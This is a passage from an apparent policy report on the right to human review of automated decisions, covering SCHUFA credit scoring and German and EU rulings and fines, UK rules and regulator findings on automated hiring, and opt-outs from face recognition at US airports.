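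That kind of answer could be very useful to someone who wants a human review. If the bank in the loan example said that its software would have approved the application with an address, the applicant would know which fact to bring to the reviewer. The court itself reasoned that people can't properly contest a decision without understanding the reasons for it.

But a clear answer can still be wrong, as CK's experience suggests, and she would have had little way to check it without something like the expert's list. The court held that a firm that wants to withhold information because it contains trade secrets or other people's data must give it to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the applicant may see. It also held that EU law does not allow Austria's rule, which generally excluded access where it would reveal a trade secret.

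OQ's case returned to Wiesbaden, where the judges ruled in her favour on 19 November 2025, more than seven years after she first asked SCHUFA for an explanation. PPC Land reports that SCHUFA must tell her which categories of data it used, rank them by influence, explain how changes in them would have altered her score, and say why a score of 85.96% meant high risk. SCHUFA may keep its formulas and comparison groups secret. The court let the Hesse regulator choose how to enforce the ruling and allowed an appeal.

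### Who has to prove that the score decided

TeamBank argued that the score was only one consideration alongside income and existing debts. The Wiesbaden judges still found that the bank relied on it enough, partly because a lender has little reason to commission its own scoring model unless the results matter. Most applicants have no such evidence, and German courts have disagreed about how to handle those cases.

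PayTechLaw's *The Determining Role of the Schufa Score in Third-Party Decisions* describes a split between lower and higher courts. The regional court in Bayreuth presumed that scores were decisive because lenders pay for them and SCHUFA is central to the credit market. SCHUFA failed to rebut this, and the court awarded the claimant €3,000 for several violations. A court in Bamberg awarded another claimant €1,000 and prohibited SCHUFA from producing that person's score solely by automated means. SCHUFA said it would appeal both judgments.

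The Bamberg order comes close to granting a human alternative, but it is hard to see what the human would do. An employee who reviewed a score before SCHUFA sent it would have little basis for changing a statistical estimate from 86% to 91%. Employees can add more by checking whether the underlying entries are correct and whether the person fits the comparison group.

Higher regional courts have asked for much more proof. OLG Nürnberg held in *Automatisiertes Scoringverfahren stellt keine automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall dar* (2025) that a mere possibility that the score influenced the lender was not enough. This is closer to the Luxembourg judgment, which left the point to national courts and created no general presumption. Claimants must then show how a bank made its decision, which is difficult because the decision was made inside the bank.

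On 21 October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice set aside the judgments in four cases about access to information from SCHUFA. ntv's *Auskunft über Schufa-Score* (2026) reports that the court in Dresden must now rehear them. According to Nicolas (2026), in *SCHUFA-Urteil*, the right to a closer explanation depends on whether the score was decisive in a company's decision. Hesse (2026), in *SCHUFA vor Gericht*, writes that SCHUFA doesn't have to disclose anything more for now, but that the judges strengthened consumers' position on proof.

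German news sites disagreed about who had won. Nicolas's headline called it a ruling in favour of the data collectors, while Bergmann's (2026), in *SCHUFA-Score*, said the court had strengthened the right to information. The new hearings in Dresden should make this clearer. Austria's highest administrative court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), has been stricter. In June 2026 it confirmed that a person can demand an explanation of the logic only if a decision under Article 22 was actually made, and that the possibility of being affected is not enough.

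### What SCHUFA and the lenders changed

SCHUFA's most visible change is a new score, launched on 17 March 2026. It uses twelve criteria, each with a published number of points, whereas the old system could draw on more than 250 factors. Consumers can see the criteria and calculate the result themselves (Fiedler 2026, *Neuer SCHUFA-Score*).

SCHUFA used to give consumers a "basic score" that differed from the one it gave businesses, according to the trade association BIIA, so people could learn little about a refusal from studying their own score. Consumers and businesses are now supposed to see the same number. SCHUFA has also stopped penalising people for comparing offers. Several enquiries within 28 days now count as one, according to the law firm PwC Legal.

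SCHUFA's old scores are still in use, however. The company says in *Are all corporate customers already receiving the new score* that about 25% of its industry-score customers use the new score, including only eight of its 100 largest score customers. It expects about half of all customers, and 25 of the top 100, to have switched by the end of 2026. Banks generally have to notify their supervisor and obtain approval before they switch. A large lender that refused someone in 2026 may well not have used the new score, which the applicant could have calculated.

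Publishing the criteria did not satisfy everyone. vzbv (2026), Germany's federation of consumer organisations, collected complaints from people whose rating had dropped from very good or excellent to "good", "acceptable" or even "sufficient", although their finances had not changed. The complaints can't show how common this is, since people whose rating improved have no reason to write. But they show that a person can understand how a score works and still think it unjust, in which case they need someone with the power to change it.

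German legislators have also been working on a legal basis for scoring. A new section 37a of the Federal Data Protection Act is meant to authorise it under Article 22's exception for national laws, and vzbv gave November 2026 as its starting date. If the section satisfies the Court of Justice, Article 22 will permit scoring with human review on request, rather than prohibit it. The industry association Bitkom (2026) supports that aim but complained in February that the draft failed to provide legal certainty, and objected in particular to an absolute ban on using address data.

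It is harder to say what lenders have changed. PayTechLaw advises them either to treat the score as a knock-out criterion, which means they must inform applicants and offer a complaints procedure, or to show that they assessed the whole application and that the score played only a supporting role. Documented human involvement may help them show the latter. This gives banks a reason to put an employee in the process, but also to care more about the documentation than about what the employee does.

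### Two fines over refused credit cards

German regulators have fined two financial companies over automated refusals. In both cases the customer seemed creditworthy, asked for the reason and got a poor answer.

In the Berlin case, a bank took credit card applications through an online form that asked about income, occupation and personal details. An algorithm combined the answers with data from external sources. The bank rejected one customer without specific justification. He had a good credit score and a high regular income, so he doubted the result and complained to the regulator, according to *German Federal Data Protection Authority imposes 300 000 euro fine against bank*, a summary by Moldova's data protection authority (NCPDP).

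The Berlin regulator fined the bank €300,000 in May 2023. It explained in BlnBDI's *Berliner Beauftragte für Datenschutz und Informationsfreiheit veröffentlicht Jahresbericht 2023* (2024) that the bank had refused to give the customer comprehensible information about why it had turned him down. The regulator did not name the bank, but Enforcement Tracker's *Deutsche Kreditbank*, an entry in a database of GDPR fines, names it. The regulator found breaches of the duty of transparency, the right of access and Article 22(3), which covers human intervention and the right to contest. The Article 22(3) finding makes sense in light of the later Dun & Bradstreet ruling, because a customer who does not know why the bank refused him can hardly contest the refusal.

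In Hamburg, a company refused credit cards to several customers with good credit ratings and did not answer them adequately when they asked why. The regulator, HmbBfDI, announced a fine of €492,000 in its *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025). The company accepted the fine, which would have been higher if it had not cooperated and made considerable efforts to improve how it handles such requests. Thomas Fuchs, the head of HmbBfDI, said that a firm whose software makes decisions about people must be able to explain the main reasons in terms they can understand.

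Neither regulator punished the use of software to refuse applications, and neither announced that the companies had to reconsider the refusals. The fines may help later applicants, especially in Hamburg, where the company changed its process. The known result for the people who complained is that the regulator agreed they should have received an explanation.

### How many fines rest on Article 22

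A reliable count would be hard to produce. Enforcement Tracker listed 3,059 GDPR fines of all kinds in August 2026, but its entry for the Hamburg case lists the articles concerned as "unknown", so a search for Article 22 would miss it. The count would also depend on the definition used. In the Hamburg case, the company was fined for poor answers to requests for information, and it owed those particular answers only because the decisions were automated.

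The table lists five fines whose grounds are reasonably clear. It is not a complete record.

| Year | Company and regulator | Fine | Conduct punished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Foodinho, Italy | €2.6 million | Couriers could neither get a human review nor contest their exclusion from work |
| 2023 | Deutsche Kreditbank, Berlin | €300,000 | The bank refused to explain an automated refusal |
| 2024 | Foodinho, Italy | €5 million | Couriers still had no human intervention or way to contest decisions |
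| 2025 | Unnamed financial company, Hamburg | €492,000 | The company answered refused applicants inadequately |
| 2026 | Uber, Netherlands | €825 million | Software suspended and removed drivers without a human, and Uber told them too little |

A broader list could include Italy's fine for Deliveroo, which was mostly about transparency, and a Dutch fine of €2.7 million for the credit agency Experian, which the law firm Loschelder compares to the Hamburg case in its *Newsletter Datenschutzrecht* (2025). The amounts are a poor guide to how seriously regulators take Article 22, because some of these fines also cover other breaches and the maximum depends on a company's turnover. Hamburg's fine is small next to Uber's, but it ranked 253rd in the database, among the largest tenth.

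Two of the five fines were for missing explanations, two were for providing no way to reach a human, and Uber's was for both poor information and decisions made without a human. None was for having reviewers who approved the software's output without properly checking it. The closest case is the Amsterdam appeal ruling on Uber's fraud reviews, but that was a civil judgment about access to information.

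One reason may be that a hollow review is harder to prove than a missing explanation. An inspector can read a bank's letter and see that it gives no reasons. To prove that a review is hollow, the inspector needs to know how long reviewers spend on each case, how often they disagree with the software and what happens to those who do. Companies may not record this, and they have little incentive to start. The pattern of fines therefore gives companies with no reviewers good reason to hire some, but puts much less pressure on companies whose reviewers approve everything the software decides.

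Slow enforcement is another weakness. Uber's fine came six years after the French complaint and four years after the last incident. The Berlin and Hamburg regulators did not say when the refusals happened, so it is unclear how long those customers waited.

### What happens when people ask

The disputes over credit are also a small test of the right to an explanation. OQ received a score and a general description, CK received a favourable profile that didn't match the one used to refuse her, and the customers in Berlin and Hamburg received answers that regulators considered inadequate. But all of these people complained or sued, so their cases are weak evidence of how often firms answer properly. A fair test would involve sending the same request to many lenders and recording every reply.

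The privacy organisation noyb has made wider allegations about CRIF, another credit agency. It says that people often do not know that CRIF uses their data for scoring and that CRIF's explanations tend to be cursory, according to datenschutz notizen's *Automated credit scoring under scrutiny in Europe*. noyb makes these claims as CRIF's opponent in a legal campaign, but they are consistent with the individual cases.

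Few people get as far as disputing their score. Most Germans have never looked up their SCHUFA score, according to a survey discussed in *SCHUFA-Score* (Fiedler, 2026). Some of them have never had trouble getting credit and have no need to look. Still, any safeguard that depends on individuals noticing errors is weaker when people don't check their scores.

*Zu viel Standardisierung führt zu ungerechtfertigter Verweigerung von Krediten* (institut für finanzdienstleistungen, 2024) reports that banks and online retailers put the share of unjustified credit refusals at about 6%. This estimate is rough because lenders never find out whether the people they turned away would have repaid, and the true share could be higher. Even at 6%, there would be far more mistakes than a handful of court cases could correct.

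### The proposal to reword Article 22

The Digital Omnibus would widen the contract exception, but Parliament and the member states have yet to negotiate it, so the current text of Article 22 still applies.

Lenders have a reasonable case for the change. The strict reading of "necessary" makes instant online credit legally doubtful even if the bank explains its refusals well and offers a prompt human review. A clearer exception would let such a bank keep its software and focus its employees on disputed cases.

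Opponents can reply that "necessary" would then mean little more than "convenient". Applicants would depend mostly on reviews they have to request, and the German cases show how easily a firm can frustrate such a review by giving the applicant nothing to contest. The proposal would be easier to defend if it required firms to send the main reasons with every automated refusal, instead of waiting for the applicant to ask.

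The Berlin and Hamburg fines would probably still stand under the change, since firms using the contract exception would still have to explain their decisions and let people contest them. Fines for having no human involved at all, like Uber's, would become harder to impose. Credit agencies would gain less than banks. The exception covers contracts between the applicant and "a data controller", and the word "a" leaves some room to argue that a bank's contract could justify an agency's score. If that argument fails, SCHUFA will still need a national law such as section 37a.

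## Automated hiring in the United Kingdom

The UK has dropped most of its prohibition on solely automated decisions, while the EU is still negotiating over its own. The UK kept the GDPR, including the prohibition in Article 22, as domestic law when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced that article with Articles 22A to 22D, which have applied in full since 5 February 2026. Employers may now let software reject job applicants on its own, as long as they tell the applicants and give them a way to reach a human. But most employers that spoke to the UK regulator thought their software only supported decisions, so they had not put those safeguards in place.

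### What Articles 22A to 22D allow

The old article's restriction on solely automated decisions, with its three exceptions, now covers only decisions that use sensitive data. For other decisions, employers can rely on their "legitimate interests", according to a legal commentary published by Chambers. They must be able to justify these interests, but they don't need the applicant's agreement.

The remaining safeguards, set out in Article 22C, require the organisation to give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. An applicant can therefore request human review, but the article contains no opt-out that would let them insist beforehand that a person read the application.

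The safeguards apply only to solely automated decisions, which Article 22A defines as those with "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Anyone applying this test must consider how far the decision rests on profiling, but the Act does not say how much involvement is enough. Article 22D lets a minister, with Parliament's approval, decide what counts as meaningful involvement in particular kinds of case. For example, a minister could specify whether a recruiter's click is enough.

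The Act has a much looser test for the intelligence services than for employers, who have to show that someone actually took part in the decision. An intelligence service's decision counts as entirely automated only if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. An override button that nobody ever pressed would probably be enough to keep a decision from counting as entirely automated.

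As in the EU, human review both helps determine whether a decision is solely automated and serves as a safeguard if it is. *Humans in the lead* (2026), a report from the London Office of Technology and Innovation, points out both roles. An employer that wrongly believes a human is making its decisions sees no need to offer a review afterwards, so its applicants get neither a human decision nor a human review.

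### What the regulator found

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), then the UK's data protection regulator, gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026. It published its findings on 31 March 2026, according to DLA Piper's *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026). The ICO concluded in its summary, *Recruitment rewired*, that many employers using automated recruitment were "likely relying on solely automated decisions" and needed more safeguards than it had seen.

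The ICO spoke to employers that had volunteered, and did not audit them. It named no companies and did not study what happened to candidates. Because they volunteered to speak to a regulator, these employers are probably more careful than average, so the problems may well be worse elsewhere. The conversations also took place before the new articles fully applied, when a solely automated rejection was harder to justify than it is now.

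Employers mostly used the tools before a candidate met anyone. The ICO's *Key findings* describes software that scored CVs and written answers, assessed people through games or psychometric tests, and in some cases judged personality from the language and tone of a video interview. Employers used it mainly for jobs that attract many applicants and for graduate posts, where CVs tend to look alike. One company received about 10,000 applications a year for 100 places.

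Employers argued that their hiring managers made the decisions, because managers looked at the scores on a dashboard and chose which candidates went through. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* explains that this argument often failed to persuade the regulator because employers could not consistently show how they stopped managers from relying too heavily on the scores when there were many applications. The ICO also frequently saw evidence that managers were unlikely to look at the scores or answers of low-scoring candidates.

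In the ICO's example of weak human involvement, a tool marks each candidate red, amber or green. The manager can open every candidate's answers and is trained to review all the scores. In practice, the manager starts with the greens, looks at some of the ambers, and glances at the reds before rejecting them. The ICO considers the red rejections solely automated, even though a person clicked to reject the candidates.

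In its example of real involvement, software ranks candidates on their answers to interview questions. A recruiter reviews every score, profile and set of answers, weighs the tool's recommendations against other material such as CVs, and decides whether each candidate progresses. In both examples, the person deciding has access to the answers and the power to depart from the score, but only the recruiter reads the applications of people the software ranked low.

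Hiring managers and psychologists also help design the scoring, but the ICO does not count this alone as meaningful involvement in the decision because it happens long before anyone applies. For example, a psychologist who decides that adaptability should count for 30% of the score is not checking whether the software later misreads a particular applicant's answer.

Other employers seem to know that software rejects applicants for them. The ICO cites a survey of 1,000 UK recruitment and personnel professionals by Zinc, a background-checking company, in which 37% reported automating rejections entirely. Zinc sells hiring technology, so its survey is not the best evidence, but the figure suggests that the practice is not rare.

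### Candidates who never learn that they can ask

Employers had not put the required safeguards in place because they did not think they were making automated decisions. Candidates could usually tell that a tool was assessing them, since they had to play a game or record a video. But most of the privacy information the ICO reviewed was too general for candidates to learn how the employer used the result. Some employers referred candidates to another company's privacy policy.

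Despite the formal failure, many employers had ordinary procedures for contesting a recruitment decision and getting a human to intervene, which the ICO called a good basis to build on. A rejected candidate who complained might well have reached a person, but would have had to complain without knowing that software had made the decision or what to challenge.

The ICO gave no figure for how many candidates asked for a human review. An employer that does not recognise its decisions as automated has little reason to count such requests. A low count would be weak evidence that candidates did not want a review, because so few of them knew they might be entitled to one.

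### Two thousand applicants

Suppose 2,000 people apply for a job. Software scores them all and rejects the 1,800 with the lowest scores. A recruiter carefully reads the remaining 200 applications and invites 20 people to interview.

| Applicants | Who decided | Safeguards under Article 22C |
|---|---|---|
| 1,800 with low scores, rejected | Software | Yes |
| 180 with high scores, rejected | Recruiter | No |
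| 20 invited to interview | Recruiter | No |

A person decided the outcome for only 200 of the 2,000 applicants (10%), although the employer can truthfully say that a recruiter personally chose everyone it interviewed. The law firm Browne Jacobson's *Algorithms in the hiring room* warns that many employers will have assumed that reviewing a shortlist meets their legal obligations, and that this assumption is often wrong.

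The recruiter can also catch only one kind of mistake. If the software lets through an unsuitable candidate, the recruiter will probably notice. If it wrongly rejects 5% of the 1,800, the recruiter will never see those 90 people. The employer won't learn about them either, because the shortlist may look excellent without them.

The ICO lets employers comply either by ensuring meaningful human involvement in every decision about a candidate or by accepting that the decisions are automated and applying the safeguards. At five minutes per application, reading the other 1,800 applications would take 150 hours, about four weeks of one person's work. At five seconds each, it would take two and a half hours, but the review would be rubber-stamping, not meaningful involvement.

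The second option takes much less staff time. If 2% of the rejected applicants asked for a review and each review took half an hour, the recruiter would need 18 hours. But only about two of the 90 wrongly rejected applicants would get a review if they asked at the same rate as everyone else. Most large employers would presumably still choose this option, since it preserves most of the time the software saves.

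Neither option requires the employer to read a random sample of rejected applications, which would be the most informative check on its software. Reading 100 of the 1,800 rejected applications would take a little over eight hours and uncover about five mistakes, enough to show that something was wrong. The ICO encourages employers to monitor outcomes for bias, but it found only a few that did so regularly.

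Some of the 1,800 may have no right to a review. Employers often begin with "kill questions", which ask for a yes or no on matters such as the right to work in the UK or a required qualification. The ICO considers that rejecting someone on such an answer is not a "decision", because the software enforces a fixed rule without evaluating the person. This makes sense for a legal bar on employment. It is less convincing for qualifications, because the employer chooses which ones to require and an applicant with a foreign equivalent may truthfully answer "no". An employer that rejects applicants with a crude filter can therefore avoid safeguards that would apply if it scored them more carefully.

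### The case for the looser rule

Business News Wales' *ICO Report Highlights Safeguards for Automated Decision-Making in Hiring Process* (2026) explains that the Act was meant to make it easier for firms to innovate with personal information, including by automating decisions. Employers told the ICO that with automated recruitment, hiring took less time, candidates were more engaged and did better in the final stages, and new staff stayed longer. The ICO accepts that the tools can process large numbers of applications quickly and consistently. A graduate with no work experience may also have a better chance with a skills test than with a recruiter skimming CVs.

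These benefits are plausible, but the evidence for them comes from the employers' own accounts and mostly concerns candidates who passed the screening, so it cannot show whether the software rejected equally good ones. The ICO surveyed members of the public, who were generally comfortable with software filtering CVs and accepted that it could reduce bias. They were warier of tools that profile someone's personality, such as online behavioural assessments.

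The looser rule could also make employers more candid. Under the old article, an employer that admitted to solely automated rejections risked admitting that they were unlawful. Now it can admit to them and keep using the software. But employers still have an incentive, though a weaker one, to overstate the recruiter's role, because claiming human involvement lets them avoid sending notices and handling challenges.

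The legal charity Public Law Project opposed the change while it was before Parliament. It argued that the clause removed people's existing right for every decision that did not use sensitive data, and risked missing a chance to improve the safeguards. The second objection fits the ICO's findings particularly well. Article 22C gives applicants a right to information but sets no deadline for providing it, and does not require employers to record how many reviews they carry out. A minister could add such requirements under Article 22D.

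### Draft guidance and a critical committee

SCL's *ICO consults on updated guidance on automation in recruitment* (2026) reports that the ICO published draft guidance on the new articles for consultation alongside its findings. The ICO also promised separate guidance on recruitment and selection, and asked developers to review how they design and market their tools. It had previously noted that many suppliers did not intend employers to use their scores to make decisions.

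The new Information Commission took over the ICO's functions on 30 September 2026, according to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026). Its guidance on AI and automated decisions was still not final in mid-November, when its *AdTech 3.0* (2026) listed the guidance as "forthcoming". Rijo's *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence* (2026) reports that the regulator is also preparing a statutory code on the subject. For now, employers have the Act, the draft guidance and the examples from the review.

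DLA Piper read the findings as a strong signal that enforcement may follow. Critics of the regulator would be less confident. In June 2026 they threatened it with legal action for "ignoring" thousands of data protection complaints and called its new way of sorting them a "digital bin" (Computer Weekly, *UK data regulator slammed over lack of action on complaints*, 2026). A rejected applicant whose employer denies using automated decisions would have to rely on that complaints system or go to court.

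In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for much stronger rules in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It warned that people often do not know when AI affects their rights, and that developers can too easily pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. In a section on the limits of human oversight, the committee found that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). It wants reviewers to be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view that is not simply shaped by the system's output.

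Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. The committee's standard is harder to meet than the ICO's. In the ICO's example of real involvement, the recruiter reads every application but also sees the software's ranking, which could easily influence how the recruiter judges the answers.

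The committee also recommended an AI Bill with prior approval for high-risk systems and a duty to disclose the use of AI and explain its purpose, according to Rijo (2026), *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*. The duty to disclose could matter most for job applicants because, if it applied whether or not a human took part, an employer could no longer avoid disclosure by misclassifying its decisions. The government had two months to respond, but the deadline passed with no commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*.

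### The European action planned for 2027

On 11 November 2026 the EDPB, the board of EU privacy regulators, chose automated recruitment as the topic of its 2027 coordinated enforcement action. National regulators that choose to join will examine how employers using candidate screening tools comply with the right not to be subject to solely automated decisions and the related right of access.

The UK is outside the board, so the action will not cover hiring only in the UK. But the participating regulators will face the same dispute over whether a manager with a dashboard makes the decisions, and under Article 22 as it stands, the answer can determine whether the practice is lawful. They can also compel employers to provide information, which the ICO's voluntary review did not do. They could ask how many applications recruiters opened before rejecting them, and how many rejected candidates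 requested a human review.

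## Face recognition at airports and the choice to opt out

An airline passenger can see the face recognition camera, whereas a rejected job applicant may never find out that software made the decision. US airports use face recognition to check that travellers are the people in their identity documents, and many travellers may refuse before the camera takes a picture. An officer or airline employee then compares the face with the document by eye. Opting out could hardly be easier, since it requires no form or reason and the human is usually standing near the machine. Yet fewer than three in a thousand travellers opt out, according to official figures from the US border.

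### The security checkpoint

At airport checkpoints with newer scanners, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) checks passengers' identity by taking a live photo and using software to compare it with the photo on their ID. The TSA calls the scan optional and says it deletes the photos except in limited cases, according to The Regulatory Review's *TSA Facial Recognition Raises Traveler Rights Concerns*. The programme had spread to more than 250 airports by May 2025, according to the Algorithmic Justice League (AJL), a group that campaigns against harmful uses of AI.

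A passenger who declines the photo still has to show an ID, which the officer checks by eye. In *You don't have to let TSA scan your face*, Miller (2026) wrote at the end of November that travellers could still opt out, "almost certainly without any major repercussions".

Many people who decline face recognition want to keep their faces out of a government system, and an audit gives them some reason to. The inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security, which includes the TSA, published a summary of the audit in September 2026. According to Cope and Ladun (2026), in *DHS Inspector General Finds That TSA is Not Properly Safeguarding Passenger Facial*, the audit found a "significant weakness" in how the technology protects passengers' data. The detailed findings are classified, so travellers can't judge how serious the weakness is.

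### The border

U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) uses similar software on people entering and leaving the country. CBP's current rule for the programme, *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens Upon Entry to and Departure* (2025), explains the procedure. CBP uses a flight's passenger list to gather photos of the people on board from passports, visas and earlier border crossings. A camera photographs each traveller, and software turns the picture into a numerical template and looks for a match among those photos. On arrival, an officer decides whether to admit the traveller. On departure, the airline often runs the camera at the gate and lets matched passengers board.

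By July 2022, U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) was using face recognition for departures at 32 airports and for international arrivals at all airports, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

US citizens can ask the officer or gate agent for a manual passport check instead of face recognition. Non-citizens have lost most of that choice. When US Customs and Border Protection (CBP) proposed its biometric rule in *Collection of Biometric Data From Aliens Upon Entry to and Departure* (2020), some non-citizens, including children under 14 and people over 79, could also choose the normal inspection on arrival. Since 26 December 2025, CBP has been able to require a photo from any non-citizen, including green-card holders, and officers can find someone inadmissible for refusing. CBP makes some allowances for religion and disability,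 case by case.

One commenter asked CBP to extend the opt-out for citizens to everyone. The agency declined, citing its duty under federal law to build a biometric record of entries and exits. It had also considered photographing all citizens, because running two processes complicates its work, but decided to keep their participation voluntary "at this time".

Travellers also get a manual check if the software fails to recognise them. CBP puts its match rate above 98%, so this may happen to up to 200 in every 10,000 travellers. Declining the camera therefore gives little protection against that kind of error, since a person should step in anyway. In the credit and hiring cases, by contrast, people needed a human mainly to correct a mistake.

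### How many travellers decline

The clearest official figures on how often people opt out of face recognition come from the border. Critics of the proposed rule thought U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) had underestimated how many citizens would refuse, so the agency measured the rate again.

| Crossing | Take-up rate | Whom CBP counted |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving by air, 2019 | 0.18% | 13,000 travellers at one airport over two days |
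| Leaving by air, 2021 | 0.28% | Outbound travellers in a study from 22 August to 1 September |
| Arriving by air | 0.13% | US citizens who went through the face recognition process |
| Arriving on foot | 0.21% | US citizens who went through the pedestrian process |

The figures for arrivals are the most reliable, because CBP calculated them from its own records as a share of citizens, the people entitled to decline. The 2019 figure represents only about 23 people. CBP describes the denominator in both departure studies only as travellers. If half of those in the 2021 study were non-citizens with no right to refuse, the rate among citizens would be 0.56%, twice the reported rate but still below 1%.

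All four rates could leave out people who tried to decline and gave up. CBP acknowledges allegations that when citizens refused the camera, staff told them they could not board or sent them to secondary inspection, a longer interview away from the main line. A citizen who then agreed to the photo would probably count as a willing participant.

These rates also may not apply at TSA checkpoints, because a domestic passenger deals with a different agency and may feel freer to refuse than someone waiting for permission to enter the country.

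### Signs, staff and queues

Many travellers don't know they have a choice. GAO's *Facial Recognition* (2020) found that CBP's privacy notices gave little information on how to opt out and that the agency did not always post them. GAO has since closed its recommendation on the notices as implemented. But CBP conceded in the 2025 rule that some locations may still have lacked adequate signs. It also said departure areas are harder to control because its staff do not manage them.

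The TSA has had similar problems. A coalition letter from EPIC (2024), a privacy organisation, includes a photo of a checkpoint at Boston's Logan airport where barriers hid the part of the sign about opting out. Even visible signs may not help much. The Regulatory Review summarises an argument by the scholar Redmon that the right to decline often exists only in theory, partly because signs use vague terms such as "biometric identity technology" instead of "facial recognition".

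Staff can also discourage travellers who know they can opt out. A TSA agent wrongly told Senator Jeff Merkley, a prominent critic of the technology, that opting out would cause a delay, according to Biometric Update's *Oversight report fuels urgency of congressional push for TSA biometrics reform*. In a May 2025 report on the TSA's programme, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, acknowledged the practical difficulties created by the programme's rapid changes but insisted that travellers must have "a meaningful opportunity" to opt out.

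CBP says it makes every effort not to delay citizens who decline face recognition, but accepts that a manual check may be slower than the camera. Even a short delay can seem risky to someone with a connecting flight, and a passenger at the front of a long queue may not want to start a discussion with an officer.

The most detailed accounts of what happens at checkpoints come from the Algorithmic Justice League's *Comply to Fly?*, which is based on 420 scorecards from domestic travellers at 91 airports, collected between March 2024 and June 2025. According to the University of Oxford's *Dr Joy Buolamwini and AJL Release Report on TSA's Facial Recognition Technology*, 99% of these travellers were not told aloud that they could opt out, and half did not report seeing a sign. Of those who opted out, 67% reported bad treatment, such as verbal abuse, public shaming and what they perceived as extra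 scrutiny.

These respondents were self-selected. AJL told people about the opt-out, invited them to submit scorecards and promoted the campaign on social media. Papers, Please!'s *Opting out of facial recognition at airports* (2024) announced the scorecard alongside an online summit on "Resisting Airport Face Scans", which would have attracted people who already disliked the technology. The campaign received an average of fewer than five scorecards per airport over 16 months.

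The selection affects some results more than others. Travellers who were shouted at by an officer had more reason to fill in a scorecard than those who had an uneventful ID check, so the 67% figure is probably too high for everyone who declines. The finding on signs is harder to dismiss, because many of these travellers knew about the opt-out and had reason to look for a sign. Ordinary passengers may well notice signs even less often.

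Some travellers prefer the camera. The TSA's PreCheck Touchless ID is a separate lane for approved travellers who opt in to face recognition. Cudahy (2026), in *American Airlines to simplify one of TSA PreCheck Touchless ID's biggest hassles*, called it "one of the best new time-savers at U.S. airports". Opting in is better evidence of consent than failing to opt out, because it takes an active step. But the lane offers a shorter wait, so its popularity doesn't show that people would choose the camera if both routes took equally long.

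### What a low take-up rate can mean

An opt-out rate of 0.13% could mean that travellers are satisfied with the camera, that they don't know they can refuse it, or that refusing takes too much time and trouble. Each is probably true of some travellers, but simple arithmetic limits how much of the low rate can be due to people not knowing they can refuse.

Suppose 13 of 10,000 arriving citizens decline. If only half knew about the opt-out, the rate among those who knew was 13 in 5,000, or 0.26%. If only one in ten knew, it was 1.3%. Better signs would therefore not lead to mass refusals unless the people who now miss the signs object much more strongly than those who read them. Most informed travellers either don't mind the camera or think refusing it isn't worth the trouble.

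An experiment could separate those two explanations. On randomly chosen days, officers could ask every passenger, "Camera or manual check?" Everyone would then know about the choice, and the camera would no longer photograph passengers by default. At some of these checkpoints, the TSA could add enough staff to make the manual check as fast as the camera. If the share of passengers choosing the manual check rose only where it was fast, delay was the main obstacle. If the share stayed below 1% everywhere, most travellers are probably content with the camera.

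The agencies could start with cheaper measures. They could ask a sample of passengers after the checkpoint whether they had known they could opt out, and compare waiting times between people who accepted face recognition and people who declined it. They could also record every request to opt out, including those that staff refused or talked the passenger out of.

Even if most travellers are satisfied, the opt-out matters to the few who have strong reasons to avoid the camera. But it puts little pressure on the agencies to change, because CBP can check 13 passports in 10,000 by hand and run the rest of the system as before.

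### ID.me and the wait for a human

The manual check at airports is quick partly because so few people ask for it. The identity company ID.me had trouble when many people needed a human at once. During the pandemic, a number of US states used ID.me to verify applicants for unemployment benefits. Software compared each applicant's selfie with an identity document they had uploaded. Applicants whom the software could not verify had to join a video call with an ID.me employee.

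In November 2022, two US House panels reported that average waits for these calls had at times exceeded four hours in 14 states. They also accused ID.me of playing down the delays. These applicants had lost their jobs and could not receive benefits until someone verified their identities, so a long wait could mean going without money for rent or food.

The video call began mainly as a fallback for people the software could not verify. In February 2022, after public criticism, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax agency, said taxpayers could choose a live video interview and avoid face recognition altogether. That created a real opt-out, but its value depends on adequate staffing. If the software takes minutes and the human option takes hours, a low take-up rate is almost no evidence of what people would prefer.

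An agency that wants to offer a fair choice would need to publish the waiting times for both routes and hire more staff when the gap between them grows. It would also need spare capacity, because a software failure or a sudden rise in applications can send many people to the human route on the same day.

### A bill in Congress and new gates

Travelers can currently opt out of face scans at TSA checkpoints under the agency's policy. The Traveler Privacy Protection Act, which Senator John Kennedy introduced in May 2025 with support from senators of both parties, would write that option into law. According to *Americans are tearing down surveillance cameras. Why not at the airport?*, the bill would also bar the TSA from making face scans mandatory and prohibit any penalty for declining.

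The bill would also make ID checks the default, according to Biometric Update's *Airlines push back against Senate effort to limit TSA facial recognition*. This could change behaviour more than a better sign would, because passengers who say nothing would no longer have their faces scanned. It would also require many more manual checks, and airlines opposed the bill. Longer queues would inconvenience passengers who don't mind the camera, though Touchless ID suggests many of them would opt in if it saved them time.

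Congress had still not passed a pause on the programme by the end of August 2026, according to The BL:UF's *TSA's Face Scan Is Optional* (2026). The TSA has expanded its use of the technology. Touchless ID ran at 15 airports at the start of the year, and the agency promised 65 by the end of March. In September, Liang's *TSA, CBP expand biometric and digital ID programs for air travel* (2026) reported that the TSA was also introducing biometric e-gates, which check travellers automatically. If these gates replace the officers who now stand beside the cameras, travellers who want a manual check will have to find someone to ask.

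## Health insurance denials in the United States

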